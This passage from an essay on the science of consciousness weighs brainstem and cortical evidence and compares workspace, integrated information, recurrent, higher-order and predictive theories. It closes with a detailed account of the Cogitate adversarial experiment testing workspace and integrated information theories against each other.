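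The stimulation evidence against a cortical role in pain is weaker than it looks, because it has the same form as the argument against the prefrontal cortex. In both cases, researchers stimulate a region, do not get the expected experience, and conclude that the experience arises elsewhere. If pain depends on a pattern spread across the insula, the cingulate and other areas, stimulating one site may fail to produce it for the same reason that stimulating the prefrontal cortex fails to change what a person sees. Anyone who accepts that defence for the prefrontal cortex should accept it for pain too. Even if the defence fails in both cases, stimulation did produce pain at eight sites in the insula. That is a small number, but it would be hard to explain if the cortex had no role in feeling pain, unless the current spread from those sites to the brainstem.

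The lesion evidence is harder to dismiss. According to Penfield, removing cortex never stopped a patient from feeling pain, and strokes in the cortex can even cause chronic pain. Redundancy might explain why these patients still felt pain, since surgeons do not remove every area that responds to pain from both sides of one person's brain. But damage to the visual cortex causes blindness, so pain appears to depend less on any single part of the cortex than sight does.

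Minert and Devor themselves call pain an exception among the senses because its message, to fight or flee, is already available at the first relay in the nervous system, while sight and hearing need elaborate processing. That makes pain a poor basis for a theory of every experience. The experience of pain could come from brainstem activity and the experience of seeing a face from cortical activity. They answer that consciousness began with pain and that the cortex later supplied more information to the same circuit. This evolutionary account is coherent, but the stimulation experiments do not test it.

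The rat experiments face the old objection about background conditions. In *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, Akbari, van Erp and Fisher (2024) set out the usual view that the brainstem regulates arousal while awareness depends mainly on the cortex. In Crick and Koch's television analogy, the anaesthetic would then only have cut the power. ScienceAlert's *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness* also gives this as the traditional interpretation of brainstem coma. The rat results complicate Devor and Baron's argument in another way. Destroying the small area where the drug works did not cause coma, although damaging a slightly larger region centred on it, about 3 by 4 millimetres, did. The small area is therefore not necessary for consciousness by itself, and Devor and Baron accept that it is only part of the explanation.

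In a study of human coma reported by IFLScience, researchers found that a small region of the brainstem linked to coma has strong connections with two cortical areas, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate. In a separate group of patients, those in a coma tended to have lost those connections, while those with milder disorders of consciousness had kept more of them. The cause of consciousness may therefore be a circuit that includes both the brainstem and the cortex. But this evidence is still a correlation, and the patients' brains also differed in their other damage.

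Animals that have lost their cortex are the best evidence that the brainstem does more than enable the cortex to produce consciousness. ScienceAlert's *What gives rise to human consciousness?* describes rats, cats and monkeys that could still play, groom themselves, care for their young and learn after surgeons had removed the neocortex. Some had the operation as adults, which makes it less likely that older brain structures took over the cortex's functions during development. If these animals feel anything, the cortex is not necessary for all experience. It is hard to tell whether they do, because experience can't be measured directly and the animals can't report it.

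A better test would leave the person awake. Researchers could try to suppress a small region such as the periaqueductal grey with ultrasound while a volunteer receives mildly painful heat, and monitor the cortex at the same time. If the pain stopped but the volunteer stayed alert and could still see and hear normally, the region would be doing more than keeping the person awake. The pain might still have stopped because signals were blocked on their way to the cortex, since circuits in the region are known to dampen pain. But if the cortex responded to the heat as usual and the volunteer felt no pain, that response would not be sufficient for pain. Freeman told MIT News that he suspects subcortical structures may matter more for pain than researchers have assumed. Ultrasound can reach these structures without surgery, but the experiment would need great care because the brainstem also controls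 breathing and heart rate.

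## Turning findings into a theory

Suppose researchers show that one circuit linking the thalamus and the cortex is necessary and sufficient for experience in people. Doctors could use the finding immediately, much as Semmelweis used chlorinated lime. But an octopus has neither a thalamus nor a cortex, so the finding would not show whether an octopus is conscious. To work that out, we would need to know which feature of the circuit matters. It might be the wiring, the job the circuit does, or the living cells in it. A theory of consciousness should identify that feature, and we should then be able to work out which systems are conscious, what they are conscious of, and why some conditions produce experience when others don't.

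### What a theory has to explain

Theorists disagree about what else belongs on the list. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, propose seven questions for every theory:

1. How can a physical or computational system have subjective experience?
2. Why is the subject who has the experiences also the one who starts the actions?
3. Does consciousness have effects of its own?
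4. What makes the difference between states such as waking and anaesthesia, and what controls the change?
5. Which functions go with consciousness, and why do they depend on it in living brains if machines can do similar things without it?
6. Why are the contents of experience so varied, and how does the brain select and combine them?
7. Does the theory apply to different kinds of system, including artificial ones?

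They wanted questions that favour no theory in advance, concern causes or functions, and apply to more than brains. They treat the first question, often called the hard problem, as a constraint. A theory must answer it, even if nobody can test that answer directly. The list is less neutral than they intended, because they also want theories to explain experience without assuming panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found throughout nature, and whether very simple things have experiences is disputed.

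In 2022 advocates of rival theories met for a public debate in Amsterdam. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, contains their statements and one from Anil Seth, who could not attend. All five contributors said their theories were meant to explain both why there is any experience and why it feels the way it does, but they agreed on little else.

### Global neuronal workspace theory

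Workspace theory grew out of a design in computer science in which many specialised programs share information through a common "blackboard". In the brain, specialised processes recognise faces, analyse speech or prepare movements, and they can do this unconsciously. The workspace is a network of neurons with long fibres that connect distant areas, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. When information enters the network, the network broadcasts it to the specialised processes, and the person can then name it, remember it or act on it. According to the theory, this general availability makes the information conscious.

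Information enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden spread of activity that keeps itself going. Neurons in the workspace and in the sensory areas excite each other, so a signal sent by one group returns to it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a signal weaker than 10 returns at half its strength, while a stronger one returns doubled, up to a ceiling of 100. A signal of 9 shrinks to 4.5, then to 2.25, and dies out. A signal of 11 grows to 22, 44 and 88, and then stays at 100. A small difference in starting strength can therefore determine whether the workspace ignites.

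The workspace can hold only one content at a time, although that content may have many features, such as the face, voice and words of someone speaking. While the workspace is occupied, even a strong stimulus may go unnoticed or be noticed only later. Ignition can also start without an outside stimulus, as when someone remembers a holiday with their eyes closed.

Dehaene considers all of this computational. He said a phone would be conscious if its apps could flexibly exchange information to reach a goal, which today's apps can't do. He also treats global availability and a system's ability to represent itself as separate dimensions of consciousness.

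Much of the evidence for ignition comes from the attentional blink. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of items, they often miss the second if it appears within about half a second of the first, supposedly because the workspace is still busy. A computer model of the workspace reproduced this effect and predicted a sharp boundary between seeing and not seeing. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, tested the prediction by asking people to rate on a continuous scale how visible the second target, a word, had been. People rated words shown during the blink either as visible as words shown outside it or as not visible at all.

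This is what ignition predicts, but the result may depend on the method. The study conflicts with the idea that conscious perception is a continuum of clarity. In response, *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* (Overgaard, 2006) compared ways of collecting reports. *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink* (Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn, 2010) also re-examined whether visibility in the blink is all-or-none. Words may be a special case, since people usually either read a short word or fail to read it. In Ward's study of coloured letters, described earlier, most people chose the middle options. A supporter of the workspace theory could reply that an experience is vague when only some of a scene's many details ignite. That is possible, and it would make gradual ratings much weaker evidence against the theory.

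Recordings from monkeys provide another kind of support. Pieter Roelfsema's team showed monkeys a dot so faint that they only sometimes reported it. Neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot. Prefrontal neurons ignited when the monkeys reported a dot, including when there was no dot on the screen. These false alarms show that ignition can occur without the stimulus, but not whether it reflects seeing a dot or reporting one, since the monkeys had to report on every trial.

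A more demanding prediction is that researchers should be able to read any conscious content from workspace neurons, in as much detail as the person experiences it. If a visual illusion distorts a line, the prefrontal cortex should represent the line as it looks to the person. In one experiment, researchers could tell from a monkey's prefrontal activity which picture it had seen, where the picture came in a sequence and whether the sequence broke a familiar pattern. Nobody has yet shown that every kind of conscious content can be read in this way.

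When asked what would change his mind, Dehaene pointed to the theory's claim that there is only one central conscious content at a time. Someone attending to a sound should not also experience a separate, competing picture, unless the brain merges the two. An experiment showing that people can have two incompatible experiences at once would seriously undermine the theory. This would be hard to show because people would have to report both experiences, and they might report them one after the other even if they had them together.

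### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi and his colleagues begin with experience itself and ask what a physical system would have to be like to have it. They start from the fact that experience exists and add five axioms, which they consider true of every possible experience:

- It exists for the subject, not for an outside observer (intrinsicality).
- It is this experience and not another (information).
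- It is a whole that does not divide into independent parts (integration).
- It has definite limits, including some things and leaving out others (exclusion).
- It has a structure, such as a face on the left of a scene (composition).

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* uses reading to illustrate integration. When you read, you experience the shapes and colours of the letters together, not separately. The rest of the theory depends on its five axioms, but some philosophers deny that all five are self-evident.

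The next step is to translate the axioms into physical terms. To have an experience, a system must have causal power over itself, and that power must be specific, unified, limited and structured in the same way as the experience. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) illustrate two of these requirements with a camera. A sensor with a million light detectors, each either on or off, can be in 2^1,000,000 states, so its state carries a huge amount of information. But the detectors do not affect one another, so each would work as before if the chip were cut into a million pieces. The chip is only a collection of separate detectors, and the information exists for the person looking at the photograph.

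Phi measures the information that belongs to the system as a whole. The calculation is easy for two nodes, A and B, each of which can be off (0) or on (1). At every step, each node copies the other's previous state.

| State one step ago (A, B) | State now (A, B) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A is now off and B is on. Only one earlier state, A on and B off, could have led to this. Before we take the wiring into account, all four earlier states are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once we do, only one is left, and the uncertainty is log₂ 1 = 0. The pair's present state therefore gives 2 bits of information about its past.

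Now consider A on its own. Its present state depends on what B was doing, and signals from outside the part count as noise. Knowing that A is off now tells us nothing about whether A was off a moment ago, so A gives 0 bits about its own past. The same goes for B. The integrated information is what the pair gives beyond its parts:

φ = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

If each node copied its own last state instead, the pair's current state would still determine its past state exactly, giving 2 bits. But each node would also determine its own past, giving 1 bit each, so φ would be 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. Like the camera, this pair has information but no integration. A system of four nodes made up of two separate copying pairs also has a φ of zero. The whole system gives 4 bits, and each pair still gives 2 bits after a cut between them, so the cut loses no information.

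This is an early version of the measure. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Integrated Information in Partitioned Boolean Nets* also gets 2 bits for the uncut pair, and labels the method IIT 2.0. The current version, IIT 4.0, measures how the present state constrains the system's next state as well as its past. It scores the particular state that the system specifies, using the formula p × log₂(p/q), where p is the probability of that state given the present one and q is its probability when the present state is not given. For the uncut pair, p is 1 and q is ¼, so the result is again 2. The final score may not be 2, because it depends on how much of this would survive cuts that may block signals in only one direction.

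The larger change is that a cause-effect structure, rather than a single number, now describes the whole experience. To build it, researchers also calculate the causes and effects of every subset of the system, and how these overlap. The structure's total amount, written Φ, is meant to correspond to how much consciousness there is, and its shape to what the experience is like. If several overlapping systems have causal power over themselves, only the one with the most is conscious.

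The proposed cause is therefore physical, and behaviour alone does not show that it is present. Mudrik and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that recognises objects and steers around them without consciously seeing them. Critics reply that a theory separating consciousness so sharply from behaviour may be impossible to test.

Boly, who represented the theory in the debate, pointed to some facts it can explain. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has many more neurons than the cortex but contributes little or nothing to experience. Its wiring consists of small modules, which would each have very low phi. People also lose consciousness in deep sleep, when neurons in the cortex keep firing but communicate less well, and in some seizures, when they fire intensely and in step. These are good explanations, but Balduzzi and Tononi mention the same facts as reasons for developing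 the theory, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse falls in deep sleep, as the theory suggests it should. However, Cleeremans and colleagues stress that this complexity neither measures nor approximates phi, and that workspace theory can also explain the fall.

Some of the theory's predictions are much more distinctive. Silent neurons should contribute to experience as long as they can fire, because they still have causal power. If experimenters made those neurons unable to fire, the experience should change even though brain activity stayed the same. A team is testing this in mice, using light to disable neurons in the visual cortex. Boly's group also argues that space feels extended because much of the back of the cortex is wired like a grid. She accepted that the theory would be in doubt if the feeling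 of space did not depend on such grids. It would also be in doubt if an approximation of phi were higher during seizures, or higher for molecules than for neurons.

Researchers cannot yet measure phi in a brain because the number of ways to divide a network into two parts grows too quickly with its size. Two nodes can be divided in only one way, ten nodes in 511 ways, and three hundred nodes in about 10^90 ways. Researchers are working on approximations for large networks. Until these exist, experiments can test what the theory's supporters infer about the brain, but not the phi values on which those inferences are supposed to be based.

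### Recurrent processing theory

Victor Lamme based his theory on the order of events in the visual cortex. For about the first 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, signals travel forwards from lower to higher areas, which pick out features such as colour, motion and faces. This forward sweep can reach frontal areas that prepare movements. Meanwhile, the higher visual areas begin to send signals back to the lower ones, and the two exchange signals repeatedly, which is called recurrent processing. If this processing spreads to the frontal areas, the person can attend to the picture, remember it and report it.

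Lamme thinks that a forward sweep remains unconscious however far it goes. In his view, recurrent processing within the visual cortex is enough for experience, and its spread to the front of the brain only adds access. This is a neuroscientific version of Block's view that people see more of Sperling's letters than they can report.

Lamme thinks recurrence matters because it lets the brain combine features. Neurons that respond to a small edge can change their activity depending on whether the edge belongs to a figure or to the background. His theory is usually classed as functionalist because it explains consciousness by this organising and combining, which recurrent signals happen to do in most brains. A machine that did the same thing in another way might therefore also be conscious.

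The first evidence came from anaesthetised animals, whose visual neurons still respond to features but no longer show the later effects of context. Masking also disrupts recurrent signals while leaving much of the forward sweep intact. Johannes Fahrenfort and his colleagues found that the face area responds even to faces people don't see, but that people saw a face only when this area interacted with lower visual areas. This might help explain why activity in the face area was not enough for the patients in Hohwy's example.

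Fahrenfort later used the attentional blink with a figure in which notched discs make people see a shape that isn't drawn. His team could tell the discs' contrast from brain activity both when a mask prevented people from reporting the figure and when the blink did. Masking disrupted the signal for the illusory shape, but the blink did not. Lamme takes this as evidence that perceptual organisation doesn't depend on attention. His theory allows that people in the blink may see the shape without gaining access to it, whereas Dehaene's theory holds that the brain organises the shape unconsciously. The all-or-none ratings can't settle this, because a rating requires access, and Lamme would expect access to fail completely in the blink even if experience did not.

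Lamme said that he would give up the theory if researchers found conscious experience without recurrent processing, or recurrent processing without consciousness. The first test is clear but difficult, because it would require drugs or light-controlled neurons that block only backward signals. The second runs into Block's puzzle, because Lamme would first want to rule out that the person had the experience but could not attend to it, remember it or report it. Taken literally, the theory also applies to too many things, since recurrent signals occur in the spinal cord and probably in every deeply unconscious brain. Lamme accepts that he needs to specify which kind of recurrence matters and how much is required.

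### Higher-order theories

When you see a red chair, your visual system represents the chair. In higher-order theories, this first-order representation can guide your hand to the chair without any experience of red. You experience the chair only if your brain also represents that it is in this state. This higher-order representation doesn't need to be conscious itself. If it did, it would need another representation above it, and so on forever.

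The philosopher David Rosenthal described the higher-order state as a thought, but later versions of the theory differ on how much it contains. In "rich" versions, it determines the entire experience. If your visual cortex represented red while the higher-order state represented green, you would experience green. In "sparse" versions, the first-order state supplies the colour, and the higher-order state only monitors how strong or reliable it is. Stephen Fleming, who presented these theories in the debate, has built a sparse model in which the higher level estimates whether activity lower down reflects something real or noise. This estimate would provide Michel and Lau's perceptual criterion, which keeps stray neural activity from producing experiences.

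Higher-order theorists usually treat the cause of consciousness as a computation in which one state monitors or represents another. A machine could in principle do this.

Their best evidence comes from experiments in which people perform equally well but report different experiences, such as Lau and Passingham's masking study. Researchers have also changed people's confidence without changing their accuracy, by applying magnetic pulses to parts of the prefrontal cortex or by training people to alter patterns of activity there. Fleming thinks that explicit judgements of confidence may use some of the same machinery as the monitoring that makes perception conscious, though he does not equate confidence with consciousness. If the two share no machinery, much of this evidence is irrelevant to the theory.

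His group has tried to find the two levels more directly. Volunteers in a scanner learned from a cue whether to expect a picture and, separately, whether to expect a face or a house if one appeared. They didn't have to respond. When the picture was of the wrong kind, the surprise showed up in visual areas. When a picture appeared unexpectedly, or an expected one didn't appear, the surprise showed up in the medial prefrontal cortex. This fits the model well, but it could also mean that the brain keeps track of whether something is there without that making anyone conscious of it.

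The obvious test would be to disable the higher-order representation and see whether people still have the experience. Fleming agreed that if they did, he would have to reformulate the theory. But he thinks the representation probably belongs to a network rather than one region, so experimenters don't yet know what to disable. Cleeremans and colleagues add that the theories don't fully explain how one brain state points at another, or how the brain chooses which first-order state to monitor. The theories also explain less about why people lose consciousness altogether.

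### Prediction and the living body

Predictive-processing accounts start from the idea that the brain never has direct access to the world and must guess what causes its sensory signals. It compares each guess with the incoming signals and uses the difference, called the prediction error, to improve the guess. Suppose your brain expects a cup to be 50 centimetres away and a signal from your eyes suggests 60. If the expectation and the signal are equally reliable, the best guess is 55. If the signal is four times as reliable, the best guess is 58:

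50 + ⅘ × (60 − 50) = 58

The brain can also reduce the error by acting, for example by moving your head to get a better view. Seth proposes that what you experience is the best guess, not the signal. If so, any change in what you experience must come from a change in what the brain infers about the world or the body, though some inferences may change without affecting experience.

This theory explains some experiences in more detail than the others. In binocular rivalry, the face and the house are competing guesses. While you see the face, signals from the house remain unexplained, and the error builds up until the guess switches. Then signals from the face go unexplained, and the cycle starts again. Hallucinations could arise when expectations are too strong for the senses to correct them. Seth and his colleagues have used artificial neural networks to imitate the different hallucinations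 caused by psychedelic drugs, neurological disease and loss of sight.

In Seth's version, the most basic predictions concern the body. The brain has to keep temperature, blood chemistry and heartbeat within limits, so it constantly predicts and regulates them. On this view, an emotion is the brain's best guess about the body's condition, which might be why emotions feel good or bad. If all perception developed from this effort to stay alive, perhaps only living things can be conscious. Seth calls this idea biological naturalism, the name Searle gave his own view.

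A computer can minimise prediction errors without a living body, so whether the cause is physical or computational depends on the version of the theory. Seth suspects that the material properties of living systems matter, but he says the idea that only living systems can be conscious is not yet testable. There is plenty of evidence that expectations change what people see and that signals from higher to lower brain areas play a part in conscious perception, but evidence for explicit sensory prediction errors in the brain is mixed. None of this evidence bears much on whether the predictions have to be about staying alive, which an experiment on visual expectations could hardly show.

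Seth's account would fail if experience changed without any change in the brain's best guess, or if minimising prediction errors were not a basic activity of the brain. These tests are less strict than they sound, because a newer "hybrid" version of the account, in which predictions travel in both directions, could accommodate evidence that experience depends on signals from the senses. The general framework also leaves open which predictions are conscious, so Seth and Hohwy call it a theory for consciousness science rather than a theory of consciousness.

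### Why there are so many theories

Dehaene said in the debate that none of these proposals, including his own, was a full theory, and suggested calling them frameworks or hypotheses. He thought there were so many because each covered only part of the subject. Fleming was less worried about the number and pointed out that other fields, such as working memory research, also have many models.

The experiments support Dehaene's diagnosis. All the theorists want to explain both conscious states and conscious contents, but most experiments on each theory address only one of the two. In a database of 503 experiments described by Mudrik and colleagues, 97 per cent of those on recurrent processing concerned content, as did 72 per cent of those on the workspace and 71 per cent of those on higher-order theories. For integrated information theory, 81 per cent concerned states. Two theories can therefore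 each collect favourable results for years without ever making conflicting predictions about the same experiment.

Even when theorists consider the same experiment, they may disagree about what it shows. If people are busy and fail to notice a shape in front of them, Lamme says they saw it, Dehaene and Fleming say they didn't, and Boly says they may have experienced some of its simple features without seeing it as a shape. Lamme remarked that such disagreements come close to matters of taste. The same brain signal can also support several theories. Fleming's model, for example, produces something that looks like ignition, but he explains it as a large prediction error rather than a broadcast.

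Theories also survive because most of them have two parts. The first is an abstract core, such as the claim that consciousness is global broadcast or higher-order representation. Scanners can't detect global broadcast directly, so theorists add a second part, a guess about where and when it happens in the brain. An experiment then tests the two together. If the expected activity doesn't appear, the theorist can drop the guess and keep the core.

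Several theorists have revised specific claims without giving up their theories. Lamme originally thought that signals had to return to the primary visual cortex for conscious vision, but no longer does. Supporters of global workspace theory stopped treating the P3b, an electrical brain response, as a marker of consciousness. Dehaene now calls it a common error to equate the workspace with the prefrontal cortex, and Fleming regards the argument over the front and back of the brain as only a starting point for comparing theories. In the first large joint test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory, some predictions of both failed, but the experiments did not directly test the core claims of either.

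Changing a guess about anatomy is often reasonable. Nobody knew enough about the brain in the 1990s to place a workspace precisely, and theorists should learn from the thirty years of recordings since. It becomes a problem when a theory's core claims allow almost any new guess. Workspace theorists have not said how many neurons must ignite, in how many areas, or how long they must fire in step. If one region fails a test, higher-order theorists can always propose that another contains the higher-order state. Integrated information theory should do better, because phi would determine which part of the brain is conscious. But nobody can calculate phi for a brain, so the theory's supporters have to argue from the general pattern of the wiring, and they could revise that argument too.

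Mudrik and colleagues want theorists to spell out how each prediction follows from the core of their theory and how central it is. A workspace theorist might say that broadcast requires prefrontal neurons, that the prediction about them is central, and that no other network could do the broadcasting. A failed prediction would then count against the theory itself. If the theorist would accept some other network, they should name it before the experiment and say what result would rule it out too.

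## Testing rival theories against each other

Itay Yaron, Liad Mudrik, Lucia Melloni and Michael Pitts built a database called ConTraSt of 412 brain experiments, published between 2001 and 2019, that bear on the leading theories of consciousness. Only 15 per cent of the experiments challenged a theory, and only 7 per cent tested predictions from more than one. The team also trained a computer program to predict from an experiment's methods alone which theory it would support. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that the program was right about 80 per cent of the time.

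This is less alarming than it sounds. Some theories have many more supporting experiments than others, so guessing from those frequencies alone would have been right about 68 per cent of the time. The best predictors were whether an experiment studied conscious states or conscious contents, which differs from theory to theory, and whether subjects had to report anything. The program had therefore partly learned which topics each theory's researchers study. When the team analysed studies of states and contents separately, methods predicted the supported theory poorly or no better than chance.

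The timings are more worrying, because researchers found roughly what the theory they were testing predicted. Those testing workspace theory found correlates of consciousness about 340 milliseconds after the stimulus on average, while those testing recurrent processing theory found them at about 230 milliseconds.

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and commit in advance to what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method for settling disputes in his field. The Templeton World Charity Foundation is funding a series of these projects on consciousness, and the first, called Cogitate, compared global neuronal workspace theory with integrated information theory. Melloni, who led Cogitate with Mudrik and Pitts, told The New York Times (2025) that scientists have no incentive to kill their own ideas.

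### How Cogitate worked

Planning began in Seattle in 2018, with Dehaene representing workspace theory and Tononi, Koch and Boly representing integrated information theory. Everyone would first register the predictions and the rules for passing, and then researchers committed to neither theory would collect and analyse the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

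Supporters were almost, but not completely, separated from the data. The project's web page, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, lists Boly as a principal investigator at one of the hospitals that recorded from patients, although other people collected the data there.

The study had 256 participants. Of these, 120 lay in an fMRI scanner, which shows fairly precisely where brain activity occurs but is slow. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. MEG follows activity millisecond by millisecond but locates it less well. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Electrodes show precisely where and when activity occurs, but only where surgeons have put them.

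For the scanner and MEG data, the team used a third of the participants to tune its analysis methods and the other two thirds for the test. This guards against choosing a method that happens to work on one set of data. Some of the study's most important results lack this protection because they come from patient recordings, which were too rare to divide.

Participants saw one picture at a time, in clear view, for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. Each was a face, an object, a letter or a "false font", a made-up symbol that resembles a letter. Each category had twenty examples, which could face forwards, left or right. At the start of each block, participants learned which two targets to look for, such as a particular face and a particular object. In that block, the other faces and objects were relevant to the task because participants had to check them, while the letters and false fonts were irrelevant.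 In other blocks this was reversed. A surprise memory test in a separate experiment confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant pictures too.

The team could therefore look for brain activity that goes with seeing a face whether or not the face matters, which removes much of the activity due to reporting and deciding. The theories made different predictions about three things:

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
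|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | In the prefrontal cortex, among other areas, whatever the task | Mainly at the back of the cortex, with nothing more to learn from the prefrontal cortex |
| What happens while the experience lasts? | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears, with silence in between | Continuous activity at the back of the cortex |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas for faces or objects with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Areas for faces or objects with early visual areas, throughout |

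### Where the content is

The team used decoding to find out whether a brain region held information about what a person was seeing. They trained a program on recordings made while people looked at faces and objects, then tested whether it could tell the two apart in other recordings. To rule out effects of the task, they trained it on trials in which faces and objects were irrelevant to the task and tested it on trials in which they were relevant, and did the reverse.

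A theory passed only if its region revealed both the category of the picture, for at least one pair of categories, and the direction the picture faced, for at least one category. The team required both because a person who sees a face turned to the left experiences the direction as well as the face.

| | Back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Face or object, electrodes (chance 50%) | over 95% | about 70% |
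| Face or object, fMRI (chance 50%) | about 75% | about 60% |
| Direction of face, electrodes (chance 33%) | about 95% | not decodable |
| Direction of face, MEG (chance 33%) | about 75% | 35% |
| Direction of face, fMRI (chance 33%) | about 45% | not decodable |

The decoding used nearly the same number of electrodes at the back of the brain (583) as in the prefrontal cortex (576), so uneven coverage can't explain the difference between the columns in the electrode data. The 35 per cent in the MEG data is barely above chance, and the signal may have leaked from regions further back.

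Integrated information theory passed, but the result is weak evidence for it. Any theory would predict that the visual cortex contains detailed information about pictures, and the theory's supporters had said in advance that this prediction was not critical. They had also correctly predicted that adding prefrontal recordings to those from the back of the brain would not improve the decoding. That result is equally consistent with workspace theory, since a broadcast passes on information that is already available elsewhere.

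Workspace theory's predictions held up well for the category of a picture but badly for the direction a face was turned. A separate analysis measured how similar the brain's responses to different pictures were, and found no sign in the prefrontal recordings of which particular face or object a person was looking at. One possible explanation is that electrodes that pick up many cells at once blur the mixed responses of prefrontal neurons. Recording from single neurons could test this. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only abstract information, such as the category. If so, workspace theorists would have to explain how people consciously see which way a face is turned. Another part of the workspace, such as the parietal cortex, might broadcast that information, but then the prefrontal cortex would be less central than the theory's supporters have usually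 claimed.

### When the picture disappears

When someone looks at a face for a second and a half, the experience seems to last the whole time. Supporters of integrated information theory expect the brain activity to last that long too, because in their theory the experience is identical to the causal structure of the active network.

Workspace theory doesn't require this. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes ignition as an update. The workspace ignites when the face appears, then stays inactive until something changes. In the meantime, the brain can store the face without continued firing, perhaps as temporary changes in the connections between neurons. When the face disappears, the experience changes to a blank screen and the workspace has to ignite again.

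Workspace theory predicted bursts in the prefrontal cortex both after the picture appeared and after it disappeared. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in this analysis picked up a burst after the picture appeared, but none picked up both. When the team searched again with looser timing rules, they found one electrode that responded both times, but after about 0.15 seconds instead of the predicted 0.3 to 0.5.

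This is the most serious result for workspace theory. Someone who sees a face vanish has a new experience, which should enter the workspace if the theory is right. The equipment was sensitive enough to detect the first burst in the same region, and the same analysis found responses in the visual cortex to both the start and end of pictures.

Workspace supporters have since qualified the prediction. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), who include supporters of both theories, describe a follow-up study in animals. They write that ignition at the end of a stimulus is "not a direct prediction" of workspace theory, because it should occur only if the participant is aware that the stimulus has ended.

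This condition is not an invention after the fact, since Melloni and colleagues had included it in the original protocol. How much the missing burst should count against the theory depends on how likely people were to notice the end of the picture. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone begins by thinking the two theories equally likely, and that integrated information theory gives an 80 per cent chance of no second burst. If workspace theory gives this only a 20 per cent chance, its probability falls from a half to a fifth:

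0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80) = 0.20

If participants often fail to notice, so that workspace theory gives a 60 per cent chance of no burst, the result hardly matters:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.80) = 0.43

The lower figure is probably nearer the truth. Participants looked straight at pictures that vanished hundreds of times, and it is hard to believe that they almost never noticed, even though nobody asked them about the disappearances and they had no reason to care. If they noticed on only some trials, the burst should still have shown up as a weaker average response in at least a few electrodes. Workspace supporters had also accepted before the experiment that the absence of the burst would challenge their theory. A better test would have participants press a button on some blocks when the picture disappears, and check whether the prefrontal burst then appears.

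Another, less noticed change in the animal protocol is that workspace supporters now predict that the workspace keeps a content active for as long as the person is conscious of it. The earlier protocol allowed the content to be stored without ongoing activity, and the human results fit that prediction better. When pictures of faces and objects were irrelevant to the task, information about them lasted only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds in the prefrontal cortex, although people were presumably still seeing them. It lasted longer when the pictures were relevant, which suggests that continued prefrontal activity has more to do with using a content than with experiencing it.

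Integrated information theory passed this test by the agreed rules, since the back of the cortex stayed active and continued to carry information about the picture's category. But the evidence was thin. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, and only 8 of the 53 that responded most strongly to faces did. Most of the others responded only when the picture appeared. Information about which way a face was turned disappeared after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds, but the rules required only one lasting feature. The MEG data on how the brain maintains content supported neither theory.

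### Which areas synchronise

The third prediction concerned synchrony, in which the electrical rhythms of two areas keep a steady relationship. On each trial, the researchers measured the gap between the two rhythms as an angle. They then took every pair of trials, calculated the cosine of the difference between the two gaps, and averaged the results. If the gaps on three trials are 10, 20 and 30 degrees, the score is

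(cos 10° + cos 10° + cos 20°) / 3 = 0.97

If the gap varies at random, the score is close to zero.

Supporters of integrated information theory expected that the brain areas that respond most to faces would synchronise with early visual areas for as long as someone sees a face. They reasoned that you see a face together with its outlines and position, so the neurons for "face" and the neurons for its edges must affect one another throughout. Supporters of workspace theory expected that the face areas would synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex, when the face enters the workspace.

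Neither theory's prediction held on the registered measure. The synchrony that appeared was early, brief and in slow rhythms, whereas integrated information theory required the fast gamma rhythm. Most of this synchrony disappeared when the team corrected for the direct response to the picture. If a picture makes two brain areas respond at the same moment, their signals will line up for a while even if neither area affects the other.

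The team then tried a different measure, which looks for areas whose signals grow stronger and weaker together. The patient recordings showed fast activity linking the prefrontal cortex with the areas for faces and objects, at about the time workspace theory predicted. Links between the object areas and early visual cortex also appeared, but were again brief. Because the researchers turned to this measure after the registered one had failed, the result is a good reason for another experiment but much weaker support than success on the registered measure would have been.

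The lack of lasting synchrony hurts integrated information theory more than its other setbacks because it counts against a claim that distinguishes the theory from its rivals. Several theories place visual experience at the back of the cortex, but integrated information theory adds that the connections there, and not just the activity, determine what the experience is like. If the experience continues without synchrony to show that the connections are involved, the activity could equally well support a rival such as recurrent processing theory.

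The theory's supporters blamed the recordings. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. With so few electrodes, the team could easily have missed synchrony between small groups of neurons, so this objection is reasonable. The supporters also complained that the team had departed from the registered plan by including electrodes that were not active the whole time the picture was shown. That objection is weaker, because the team reports similar results using only active electrodes.

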